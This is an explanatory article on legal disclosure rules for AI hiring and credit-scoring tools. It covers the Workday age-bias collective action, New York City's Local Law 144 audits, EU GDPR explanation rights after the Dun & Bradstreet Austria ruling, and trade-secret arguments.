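On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can opt into. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. Lin answered that everyone in the group raised the same question, whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, and that this question was "susceptible to common proof", as MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) reports. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system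 in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had tried to remove the claims brought under California law, but the judge ruled that the company's headquarters in the state gave them a solid enough basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

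*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Workday's two latest filings, made on 10 November 2026. One opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins the second motion, the collective will become individual suits, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few applicants could afford the statistical evidence that a disparate-impact claim usually needs, so a break-up could end many of the claims without a ruling on whether the software is biased.

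Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by Marbella, it said that customers keep full control of hiring, that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. But an input such as graduation year could act as a proxy for age, and the statement includes no test results.

### What the Workday case has revealed so far

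Workday's filings describe three of the features at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Two companies built them, using different training data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. These descriptions outline what the features do but don't show which words or dates in a resume raise or lower a score.

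Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective. The objection is serious, because software can't have harmed an applicant it never assessed. But rejected applicants can't normally see whether an employer had switched on a feature, so they depend on records held by Workday and its customers.

Workday also says the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The members of the collective could supply their own ages, but they are all over 40, so the expert would still need to know how younger applicants fared to show a disparate impact.

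The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't, and Workday says they describe the same outcomes at both, rejection or silence. This comparison reveals little, because individual applicants could hardly notice even a large bias. Suppose employers without the feature advance 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with it advance 10% and 6%. An older person who sends 100 applications to each kind of employer will get about 91 rejections from the first and 94 from the second, a difference that is hard to notice. Yet the ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 0.9 at the first kind of employer and 0.6 at the second.

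These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Nearly four years into the case, the public evidence doesn't show whether the software favours younger applicants.

In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, the maker of Match Score, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Marbella reports that they say its rankings rely on what are in effect credit reports about them. The act requires companies to disclose such information to the people it describes and correct disputed data. If the lawsuit succeeds, applicants could therefore see the facts a company holds about them, though not necessarily how its model weighs those facts.

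### Published ratios without reasons

New York City requires some disclosure without a lawsuit. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer's main duties are to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

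The auditor compares groups' selection rates using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. None of the three duties requires the employer to meet a minimum ratio or explain a low one. An applicant may learn that a tool selects Black women at 60% of the rate for white men, but not whether the cause is biased labels, a proxy or a real difference in qualifications.

The audits also cover only race and sex. If Workday's software penalises older applicants, as the collective alleges, an audit that follows the law could miss it.

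Many employers can avoid the law. Under city rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several could conclude that it has nothing to publish. By September 2024, only about 25 companies had filed audits, and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had stopped using such tools, so the low number doesn't prove that most employers were breaking the law.

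The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same 32 companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the agency. This was a serious weakness because enforcement relied on complaints, especially as applicants who don't know about a tool are unlikely to complain about it. The agency accepted most of the recommendations and said it would interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

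State laws take other approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills. The Connecticut rule doesn't by itself give applicants any information, but it gives employers a stronger reason to ask vendors how their software works before buying it.

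### Reasons without ratios

European law gives individuals a stronger right to an explanation. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the automated assessment.

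The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not provided it, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, and that court asked the EU court what the agency had to disclose.

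An expert appointed in Vienna had proposed a long list of disclosures, including the data used about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and other people's scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. In February 2025 the EU court instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough.

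The court suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, describing how far a change in someone's data would have altered the result. It did not prescribe which change a company must describe, so CK might not learn whether her sex had mattered. She also would not learn from the explanation how often the agency rejected other women.

The GDPR right applies to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as online recruitment without human intervention, an example the regulation itself gives. An employer may therefore argue that the right doesn't apply when a recruiter makes the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it lets people ask for the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person was involved. Many hiring tools count as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start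 date for Article 86, but EU lawmakers have since worked on postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose an employer's software gives lower scores to older applicants.

| Source of information | What a rejected applicant could learn | Would it expose the age bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The tool's use, the qualifications it assesses, and selection ratios by race and sex | No, because the ratios leave out age |
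| Illinois's notice | That the employer uses AI | No |
| The GDPR | Which of the applicant's data the software used, and how | Perhaps, if it used age directly, but a proxy would be harder to recognise |
| A collective lawsuit | Whatever the parties have to disclose | Only with the ages and results of many applicants |

### The case for secrecy and the replies

Developers have valid reasons to keep a model private. EU law protects information as a trade secret if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can meet that test, since a competitor could copy the weights without paying for the research behind them. Full disclosure can also reveal information about other people, as the expert's list in CK's case would have done.

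Another worry is that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works. Job seekers already use AI to tailor their resumes to AI screeners. Margrét Bjarnadóttir of the University of Maryland told Marbella that some people call this an arms race. The argument is much stronger for hiring than for sentencing, because an applicant can change the verbs on a resume but a defendant can't change past arrests. Even in hiring, if changing a few verbs can raise an applicant's score, the screener probably doesn't measure ability very well.

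The commercial argument is also weaker for some products than for others. Predictions of rearrest based on two facts from a court file were about as accurate as those from COMPAS, so its secret weights seem to add little accuracy. The argument is stronger for a large language model that was very expensive to train, but its developer could let auditors run thousands of paired tests without giving away the model.

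A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, likewise argues that laws need revision if they treat trade secrets as an automatic reason to refuse access. European courts can already protect secrets during a case by limiting access to a few people, closing hearings and publishing redacted judgments.

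Wisconsin's judges could have tried something similar by asking Northpointe to show them the formula in private. Confidential review would also let someone verify an explanation that the individual can't check alone. CK, for example, had no way to check whether the agency's account was true. But the reviewer needs enough skill and time, and New York's agency missed most of the possible problems in audits that companies had already made public.
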